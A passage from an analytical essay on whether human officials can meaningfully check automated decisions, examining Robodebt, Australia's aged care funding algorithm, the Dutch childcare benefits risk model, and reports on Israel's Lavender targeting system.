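The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017. DSS gave him new in-house legal advice that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior DSS officers gave him the 2014 warning and told him, falsely, that DHS had since changed its process to meet the concern. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then used his report to answer critics. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

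It has been harder to establish what particular people knew. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior public servants had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a massive "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then uncovered much more evidence, and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in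 criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

These findings suggest that one more approval would not have saved the scheme. Taylor had warned about it as a compliance officer, and DSS had warned about it before the first pilot.

### The number of victims and the compensation

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The other 52,000 or so had false debts asserted against them but paid nothing.

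The Royal Commission gives slightly lower amounts, with A$746 million refunded to the same 381,000 people and A$1.751 billion in debts written off. The A$1.751 billion probably includes the refunds, because it is so close to the court's total for all the debts, so adding the two amounts would be a mistake.

Larger counts of people include cases other than averaged debts. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, put the class action's membership at some 648,000 people who had received repayment notices, almost a third of whom got no money from the settlement. That share fits the gap between 648,000 and 433,000. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "more than 500,000 victims", which is best treated as a political round number. The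 counts of reviews are higher still, probably because DHS could review the same person for several different years.

The 2021 settlement paid about A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. After the Royal Commission's evidence came out, the claimants' lawyers appealed, and the government agreed to a new settlement. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the old orders and approved a further A$475 million, with up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The new settlement covers a claim for misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme. Because the parties settled, no court has tried the misfeasance claim.

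About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the class action settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The article puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion.

### The Royal Commission's proposals on automation

According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the Royal Commission called the removal of human intervention a key factor in the harm and argued that a trustworthy system needs "human agency at its centre". Its formal proposals were more modest. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. It said that people affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language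 how their automation works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit these systems.

Neither recommendation would require an official to check a debt before the letter goes out. They might still have done more good than having an official sign off each debt, because one expert who read the averaging rule could have found the error in every case at once. The Royal Commission also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-level social security decisions, which would make it harder for a department to keep losing the same argument in private.

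The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but the two on automation were only to "consider" reform. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily in April 2026, nothing had changed on either. Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticisms of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms better protect individual rights but have little effect on the deeper causes.

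Some ministers concluded from Robodebt that automation is acceptable if a person stays involved. When critics compared automated planning in Australia's disability scheme to Robodebt, the responsible minister, Bill Shorten, replied that the scheme's assessments kept a human in the loop and that staff could modify people's plans, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

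## Officials who cannot change the result in Australian aged care and disability support

Since November 2025, an algorithm has set how much the Australian government will pay for an older person's care at home. An assessor interviews the person and an official called an assessment delegate approves the result, but neither is allowed to change it. Even an assessor with the information, time and willingness to disagree therefore lacks the first of the four conditions, the power to change the result.

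### How the Integrated Assessment Tool works

The Support at Home program pays for services such as cleaning and food preparation so that older people can stay out of residential care. It has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an analysis in Hindustan Times. A mistake of one level changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

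A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which can matter almost as much. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help the government had approved for them, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

Assessors record the interview in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a long digital questionnaire, and choose which of its 11 clinically validated tests a person needs. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) allows non-clinical assessors to do home support assessments, while clinical assessors do the more comprehensive ones.

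The algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers. The first covers what the person can do, such as washing or walking. The second covers how well the person's needs are already met, so a man whose daughter helps him shower may score differently from an equally frail man who lives alone. The third covers "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar scores.

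*Aged care single assessment system*, by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based, which is right in the sense that the same answers always produce the same level. But an official explained in one of the released emails that the third layer consists of regression equations, which combine answers using weights estimated from data. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but omit these equations. The official argued that the algorithm was still not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. The department didn't publish information about how it classifies people until 6 October 2026, almost a year after the program began.

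The last official in the process is the clinical delegate. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) says that clinical delegates can approve a person for every classification level under the Aged Care Act 2024. But the Act also requires delegates to follow the method in the Rules, and the department reads the Rules as ruling out any ongoing level other than the algorithm's. On that reading, a delegate can approve only one of the eight levels for a given set of answers.

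### The case for removing the override

The department told assessment organisations about the restriction just before the program began, when it issued a new edition of its manual. According to the talking points, if an assessor plans to recommend ongoing home support, the algorithm's outcome "must be accepted by the assessor". The manual's notes say that assessors should not, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4. Assessors can still override the outcome to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care.

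The software kept its override function, which asks the assessor for a reason. Assessors may still be able to use it, but not lawfully. The department said it would monitor use of the function and raise any improper use with their employers, the assessment organisations, through contract management, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. These organisations share A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts, according to the ANAO, so they have good reason to stop their assessors from using the function improperly.

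The government's main argument is consistency, a serious argument that critics of the algorithm tend to pass over. If assessors can change the level, two people with the same needs may get different amounts because they had different assessors. A family might also persuade a sympathetic assessor to raise the level, and since funding is limited, somebody else would wait longer.

The department also argued that it had no legal choice because the Rules are prescriptive. This explains why assessors currently can't override the result, but it is a poor reason for the policy because the government wrote the Rules.

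Letting assessors override the algorithm could make results worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm gets 100 of every 1,000 levels wrong. If assessors correct 60 of these but wrongly change 45 of the 900 correct ones, 85 people end up with the wrong level. If they wrongly change 90, the total rises to 130, which is worse than the algorithm alone. To tell whether an override would help, the department would need to know how often assessors are right when they disagree with the algorithm.

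### The case against

A formula can be consistent and still be wrong. Robodebt applied the same income averaging to everybody, and an algorithm that underfunds everyone with dementia is also consistent.

According to an analysis in Hindustan Times, designers of a tool like this would ideally assess a large number of people, find out what care they need, and then check whether that care leads to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that anyone did this for Support at Home. Instead, experts estimated from people's answers how much support each person would need. The analysis adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the algorithm combines the tests. It also suggests that the algorithm may systematically set funding lower than experts would. This has not been established, but it would be the most damaging criticism if it were.

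Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. She objects to how the government uses the questionnaire, which can either inform an assessor's judgement or replace it.

In 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial, which it now cites as the basis of the algorithm. Taylor Fry, the government's consultancy, reviewed the data mainly to judge whether they were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside funding assessments. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

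Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants took the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. This is a reason to want a human check on the cases of people with dementia, though it doesn't prove that the algorithm underfunds them.

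The department has since pointed to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to revise the algorithm. These are better evidence than the trial alone, but assessment answers can't show whether level 4 pays for enough care for the people who get it.

### Whether control over the answers is enough

The department prepared a response to the concern "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". It said that assessors still use that judgement when they complete the tool. It reasoned similarly about First Nations clients, saying that assessors can't override the outcome for them but should consider using the culturally appropriate tests. By this reasoning, assessors should correct a wrong result by looking for a wrong answer entered in the tool.

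Assessors use skill and have some authority over the result. Suppose an assessor visits Joan Ellis, an invented 84-year-old with Parkinson's disease, who says she showers without help. The assessor notices bruises on her arm, asks her to show how she steps over the edge of the bath, and records that she needs help, which may raise her funding level. If the assessor later notices a mistake, the delegate can ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision.

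Now suppose every answer is right and the level is still too low. Perhaps Ellis freezes without warning at night, and the questionnaire doesn't ask about that, or the formula gives the answer little weight. Assessors control the facts that go into the formula but can't change how it uses them, so the assessor could get Ellis the right level only by entering something false.

They also need to know how the formula works to use even that control well. For example, an assessor deciding whether to run an optional test can't tell whether the result will affect funding. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a well-informed subordinate gains real authority because a less informed superior follows the subordinate's recommendation. The assessor is the best-informed person in the process but has no way to enter a recommendation, because the algorithm accepts only answers.

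An assessor who does work out which answers affect the result may be tempted to exaggerate them. Removing the override could then make funding less consistent. The department would struggle to detect this because an exaggerated answer looks like any other and, unlike an override, leaves no written reason on the file. How often assessors exaggerate answers is unknown.

If the answers are the main safeguard, the department should have protected their quality. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department hadn't enforced the quality controls in its contracts or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* (UA.News, relaying The Guardian). An assessor on the phone wouldn't have seen Ellis's bruises, and Weisenberger (2026) reports in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*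 that one in four people are assessed by phone and never meet their assessor.

The results of reviews suggest that many first decisions warranted reconsideration. A person who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. According to figures in Aged Care Guide, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59 per cent of those they ruled on. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59 per cent isn't the algorithm's overall error rate, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to ask for a review.

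If the department's reviewers must follow the same Rules, they presumably change a level mostly by changing the answers behind it. The 132 successes would then support the department's view that bad answers cause many bad results. But someone whose answers were all correct would gain nothing from a review, even if their level was unsuitable.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The restriction became a political issue within months. On 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review in *Commissioners welcome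 Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

Anderson published a 104-page report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, and the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. He welcomed the information released on 6 October but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

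He was harsher about the law, saying the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. A year earlier, the department had assured assessment organisations that the restriction was based on "clear legal guidance".

Anderson also rejected the impression that the department had tested and consulted on the system it was using. The trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to Aged Care Guide, officials' evidence to a Senate hearing also showed that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department had tried out the questions on 22,000 people, but this did not test the algorithm.

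The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that he called many of the outcomes inappropriate, but this is best read as a judgement on the concerns people had raised. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) points out that this complaint illustrates the possible harm and is not a statistical evaluation. Anderson's case for an override therefore rests on the lack of any way to correct a bad result, and it would hold even if bad results were fairly rare.

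One of his ten recommendations was that Parliament should let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. This would give the power to the official who already signs the decision. To use it well, the delegate would also need time to look at the case and a good account of it from the assessor who met the person. The change would partly answer the consistency argument, because delegates would have to meet a legal test and the department could compare their decisions.

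### The government's reply

The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Under that process, announced in July 2026, assessors who think a result is wrong can refer it to the department. Anderson doubted that this was enough. The process gives assessors a formal way to disagree, which they lacked before, but someone in the department makes the decision. A person placed one level too low whose case is otherwise ordinary may not qualify.

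On 16 October, ten days before the report came out, the government announced another review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Anderson welcomed this but still wanted the law changed. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right".

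Others want to move faster. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill that would let assessors change the algorithm's results when they judge, on clinical grounds, that it has made a mistake. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. According to an online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed a bill to restore human control and the government is blocking it. HeadTopics reports that a Senate committee has also recommended changing the law to let humans intervene at the point of assessment.

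Under the review routes, an older person first receives the wrong level, and then somebody has to challenge it. An override at the assessment could put the right level in the first letter.

### Computer-generated disability plans

Australia is making a similar change in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after a needs assessment. Critics call it "robo-planning".

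In late 2025 Guardian Australia reported that the agency running the scheme had told staff in an internal briefing that they would not be able to amend the computer-generated plans. Bill Shorten had earlier defended the scheme's automated planning by saying that staff could modify people's plans. The agency responded publicly that real people will always approve plans.

Both statements can be true, because in aged care a person approves every level but can't amend it. The agency's assurance therefore doesn't address the complaint, which was about amending plans. The assurance's value to a participant depends on whether the NDIS legislation that Parliament passed in August 2026, and the rules made under it, allow the approving official to change a budget.

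An official who can't amend a plan might still be able to refuse to approve it. Refusal can help the participant if it sends the case to someone who can change the budget and the participant keeps their existing support in the meantime. If it only sends the same answers back through the same formula, it delays the plan without changing the budget. Someone with no current support might then be better off if the official approved an inadequate budget than if the official kept refusing.

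Even an official who has to sign can do some useful work. An aged care delegate can notice a missing answer or a contradiction between two answers and ask for a correction. The signature also produces a formal decision that the older person can ask the department to review. This is roughly what a court clerk does when entering a judge's order, and it is fine as long as the government describes it accurately. The government could truthfully tell Joan Ellis that an official had checked her assessment for errors, but not that an official had decided how much care she needs.

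## Officials who cannot see the reasons in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay large sums. The tax administration used a learned system, the risk classification model, to choose applications for officials to check. The officials could change the result, unlike the delegates in Australian aged care. But nobody told them why the model had picked a case, so they lacked information, which is another of the four conditions for real authority.

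Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the algorithm often blamed for the scandal, describes it as a small but important part of what went wrong. The algorithm selected people for checks, but officials ordered the repayments, including from many parents it had never selected.

### How the model chose applications

Childcare benefit covers between a third and 96 per cent of the cost of registered childcare, and low-income families get the most. The benefits service, then part of the tax administration, pays it in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents can end up owing money. The service started using the model in April 2013. Politicians wanted tougher action on benefit fraud, particularly after it emerged that a criminal group had claimed benefits in the names of people it had brought over from Bulgaria.

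*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the fullest description of the model. Developers trained the model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. It compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with those examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between home and nursery. Each indicator carried points on a scorecard, and the total gave a risk score between 0 and 1. Applications that more closely resembled the incorrect ones scored higher.

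One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough to trigger a check on its own. The regulator found records of this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said it had used it since 2013. Nationality has some legal relevance because a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully to get the benefit. But the indicator didn't measure lawful residence, so a Portuguese nurse registered in Utrecht would have got the same points as someone with no right to stay. The regulator pointed out that the service could have used the actual legal condition, which an official could have checked: Dutch nationality, EU nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality, or a valid residence permit.

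Applications with low scores went through automatically, while those with the highest scores went to an official. An employee told the regulator that officials received 100 applications a month, but that can't be right for the whole period. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits service itself, counts about 26,000 childcare applications selected by November 2019, or about 325 a month. The model also selected 67,000 housing benefit applications.

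The official who received a case had to decide whether the applicant was entitled to the benefit, usually after asking for evidence. The tax administration confirmed to the regulator that this official "does not know why the system selects a case".

### Searching without a reason

Suppose Ana Sousa, an invented Portuguese nurse, applies for childcare benefit and gets a risk score of 0.86. Her nursery is next to the hospital where she works, 25 kilometres from her home, and the distance accounts for much of the score. An official who knew the distance had raised her score could ask why she uses a nursery so far away, get a sensible answer and release the payment.

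An official who doesn't know why an application was flagged has no particular question to ask. They know only that it is one of the riskiest that month. They can't tell whether it resembles past fraud or past mistakes, because the training examples were incorrect applications, with no distinction between the two. They would naturally ask the parent for everything, including the contract, the invoices, the hours and proof that she paid her share.

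A broad search is likely to find something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official checks ten requirements and that any family has a 5 per cent chance of a harmless defect in each. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

compared with 5 per cent for a single targeted question. A family picked at random would also have a 40 per cent chance, but the official mostly sees families picked as high-risk, so every missing signature seems to show that the selection was right. Sousa, meanwhile, can't clear up a suspicion that nobody can explain to her. Amnesty reports that parents who asked what was wrong with their applications, or which evidence was missing, often got no answer.

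Officials stopped many benefits because parents had not fully answered requests for information. Dienst Toeslagen examined 100 model-selected childcare applications in which the benefit was stopped. Officials had written to 92 of these parents for information and had no complete reply from 88. The law required officials to send a reminder and allow time to answer it before stopping the benefit, but they sent one to only six of the 88. As in Robodebt, a parent could lose money because a letter went unanswered, without anyone establishing that the claim was wrong.

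The service kept training the model on new examples of correct and incorrect applications, which could include the official's finding. For example, two groups of 1,000 families might each have 100 incorrect applications. The model sends officials 200 families from the first group and 20 from the second, and they find 20 errors and two errors. If the developers treat every unchecked application as correct, the first group appears ten times as likely to make mistakes, and the model will select even more of its members. Training only on checked applications removes this distortion, because both groups then show an error rate of 10 per cent.

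It isn't clear which of these the service did, and it kept no record of training before March 2016. The history of the nationality indicator is some evidence against a loop that kept getting stronger. By mid-2018 the indicator no longer helped to predict incorrect applications, and it disappeared from the scorecard. But a later government analysis found that another indicator, "age-BSN" (BSN is the Dutch citizen service number), also had a discriminatory effect, and that the people selected were often single, on low incomes and not Dutch.

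Officials also created a better-documented feedback loop. After a check, they could mark a parent for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change straight to manual review. They marked 91 of the 100 parents whose benefit had stopped, but only three of 100 whose benefit stayed the same. To the officials' credit, a clean file usually ended the suspicion. The mark also seldom led to new demands for evidence.

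### How much the model decided

Officials lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases the model selected and left it unchanged or raised it in the rest, so they were not rubber-stamping the scores. But the figure doesn't show that the model was good at finding mistakes, because it includes cases where parents didn't reply and there is no random sample of applications to compare it with.

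Dienst Toeslagen compared the childcare applications selected by the model with others that officials had checked because the parent received a large amount of benefit. In a sample of 500 applications from each group, the government later recognised 146 of the model-selected parents as victims of the scandal, and 145 of the others. Once officials were checking a parent, selection by the model seems to have made little difference to how the parent was treated.

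The study supports a narrower conclusion than the service's, which was that there was no sign officials treated parents more harshly after the model selected them. The service regarded the comparison group as high-risk too, so the study compared one group of suspected parents with another. Testing whether suspicion itself made officials harsher would have required parents chosen at random, with officials unaware of how they had been chosen. The researchers also recorded only what officials did, not whether their decisions were right.

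The model selected more than 80,000 people across both benefits, about 5,500 of whom were also recognised victims. According to Amnesty International, the government had compensated 19,000 parents by June 2021, so the model selected at most 29 per cent of the victims. The true share must be lower, because the government recognised more victims after that date and some of the 5,500 came to officials' attention over housing benefit.

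Officials corrected a similar share of the model's selections for housing benefit and childcare benefit. The service labelled 11.8 per cent of the selected childcare applicants as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", compared with 0.9 per cent of the selected housing applicants. The service thinks this may be because, during some periods, any debt above a certain size led directly to the label. Childcare debts could be very large, and the label did parents serious harm.

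The model still harmed people who never had to repay anything. Sousa would have had a higher chance of a check because she wasn't Dutch, and as a new applicant she would have waited for her money while an official went through her papers. That would have been discrimination even if the official had cleared her. Amnesty says selection suspended payments to parents who were already receiving benefit, while the service says it kept paying them the old amount during the check. The service's account is more detailed, but the service also admits that in some procedures it stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder, so some parents did lose payments before the check was over.

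### Fraud teams, the law and the courts

Officials also chose whom to investigate without the model, sometimes by cruder methods. From 2013 a joint team in the tax administration looked for organised fraud, often by investigating a childcare agency and the parents who used it. In 2014, after a report of possible fraud by 120 to 150 Ghanaians, officials retrieved the details of every Ghanaian who had applied for benefit since the start of 2013, more than 6,000 people. They ran a similar search for Bulgarians. The model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, but these searches could include Dutch citizens who held a second nationality. According to Amnesty, officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

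The service also had a financial reason to find fraud, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its new methods. An advisory committee described the service's attitude as "institutional bias", and the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) also cites the term.

The debts were so large mainly because of how the service read the law. It could reclaim the whole benefit if a parent had not paid all of her own contribution or if a contract lacked a signature. For example, a parent on a low income with childcare costs of €15,000 a year would receive 96 per cent of that, or €14,400, and have to pay the other €600 herself. If she paid only €500, the nursery would have received €14,900. A benefit based on that amount would be €14,304, so she would owe €96. Under the all-or-nothing reading she would owe €14,400, 150 times as much. A parent on a high income with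 the same nursery bill would owe about €5,000, because she had received less benefit.

If an official had also labelled her a fraudster, the debt would have led to another label without any further check. Amnesty reports that parents who had been called fraudsters and owed more than €3,000 were by default recorded as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which meant they couldn't repay in instalments. The service used the threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests more quickly. A debt of €14,400 doesn't show what a parent intended, and under this rule no official had to consider it.

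In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the service, wrote in a memo that it had treated parents wrongly in one of its investigations of a childcare agency and should compensate them. Managers didn't follow her advice, and Palmen, like Colleen Taylor in Australia, had no power to stop the problem herself. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the service's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

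Parents could appeal, but the highest court for these cases, the administrative law division of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Under that reading, a family could lose its benefit for the year over a shortfall of €100. The judges accepted this even though they were independent, could see the file and had the power to overturn a decision. Telling the official why the model had selected a family would have made the search fairer, but it wouldn't have changed what the official had to do after finding a shortfall.

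### Fines and redress

The service stopped using the model in November 2019, when it moved the staff to a growing backlog of objections and complaints, and abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because it didn't comply with data protection law. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

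The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). It found that the service had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and had unlawfully used nationality in the model and in searches for organised fraud. It held that both uses were also discriminatory. The minister accepted the findings. *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline of privacy cases by the law firm Holla, lists a further fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraud. That list covered more than 244,000 people, and the tax administration used it when assessing both tax returns and benefit applications.

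These fines were for the misuse of personal data. Compensation for the parents is separate and has taken much longer. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, but only 19,000 payments had been made. The recovery organisation, set up in 2020, was still offering compensation at the end of 2024.

That compensation covers parents the service treated wrongly, whether or not the model had selected them. Amnesty also wants people who were selected partly because they weren't Dutch to be compensated for discrimination, which would include some who never had to repay anything. In December 2024 the service still called it an open question whether people should be compensated for the use of the model.

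The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since turned to the tax administration's other selection tools. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it urgently asked for a plan to test them against European data protection law, including the article on automated decisions. It received the plan that December and replied the following February with *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

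### Student grants and visible reasons

Officials can know why a system has selected someone and still discriminate. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. The profile used the type of course, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. Officials picked students from the high-risk group, and inspectors visited them at home.

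Anyone who knew the profile could work out why a student had a high score, and a short distance between two addresses gave the inspector something definite to check. But students with a migration background were heavily over-represented among those checked, even though the profile didn't use nationality. The government apologised in 2024 and later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. If Ana Sousa's official had seen "not Dutch" next to her score, they might have recognised a bad reason for suspicion, or they might have searched harder. Experiments have had mixed results on whether officials follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

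Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that governments should stop using risk profiles altogether in social security, policing and migration, and that human review is not a sufficient safeguard. A profile singles people out because they resemble others who broke a rule, whatever they have done themselves. The benefits service replies, fairly, that it can't check every application by hand and needs some way to choose, but it could choose without a risk score. It could check some applications at random, or use facts about the individual case, which Amnesty distinguishes from profiling. If a parent claims for 40 hours of childcare a week and the nursery reports 20, both the official and the parent know what needs explaining.

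## Officers with seconds to decide in military targeting

Time is the third of the four conditions for real authority, and reviewers in military targeting seem to have had the least of it. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told reporters of spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, whereas Dutch benefits officials could spend weeks on a parent's file. The evidence is thinner than for Robodebt or the Dutch scandal, because most of it comes from unnamed officers and officials, and armies keep their targeting records secret.

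### What the officers said about Lavender

The journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’* in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and used AI to choose targets. They described a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

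According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt these lists early in the war, but didn't require them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said the human reviewer was often only a "rubber stamp" and spent the 20 seconds making sure the target was a man. According to the investigation, as quoted by iSideWith, officers treated the output "as if it were a human decision".

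Checking the target's sex could catch some mistakes, since a woman on the list was presumably there in error, but it could not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a fighter. An officer working this way therefore has almost no authority over whether a man is treated as a fighter. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the error rate from the investigation as 10 per cent. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that ten of those 100 are women. The check removes the ten women and leaves 90 mistakes among 990 people, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent.

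If the 10 per cent rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of how many people died by mistake, because the army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces denied most of this in a statement to the Guardian. The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. Its procedures, it said, also require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. A few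 days later a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender, UPI (2024) reported.

Both sides therefore agree that the database exists and that intelligence staff use it to find targets. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and a 10 per cent error rate rest on the officers' testimony. The Guardian published its own report, but +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports rely on the same witnesses. Testimony from six people with first-hand experience is still much better evidence than a single leak. The 20-second figure is weaker than the others because it comes from one officer describing their own habit.

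Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. It notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, and that the military says its staff work on them day and night. The rest is easiest to reconcile if the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. A busy unit can decide that 20 seconds is enough for the independent examination a directive requires.

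This explanation doesn't resolve every contradiction. The military says it has no AI system that predicts who is a terrorist, while the officers describe one that marks people as suspected fighters. Perhaps staff drew up the lists from the database and the two sides disagree about what to call the software. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. Its author had earlier argued that Gospel, another Israeli system, played a limited role in targeting, but found that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. The commentary also concludes that Israel has used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

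### How many officers a careful check would need

The time an officer spends on each target determines how many people an army needs to review a list:

| Time per target | Targets per officer in an eight-hour shift | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Person-hours for 37,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 5.6 | 206 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 167 | 6,167 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 500 | 18,500 |

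At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. At half an hour each, the same list would take 63 officers a full eight-hour shift. A large army can find 63 officers, so a lack of time to review 1,000 targets properly is mostly the result of a decision about staffing or how soon to strike. Even for 37,000 people, 100 officers could spend half an hour on each in a little over three weeks. That is a long time at the start of a war, but the officers would be deciding whether to kill someone.

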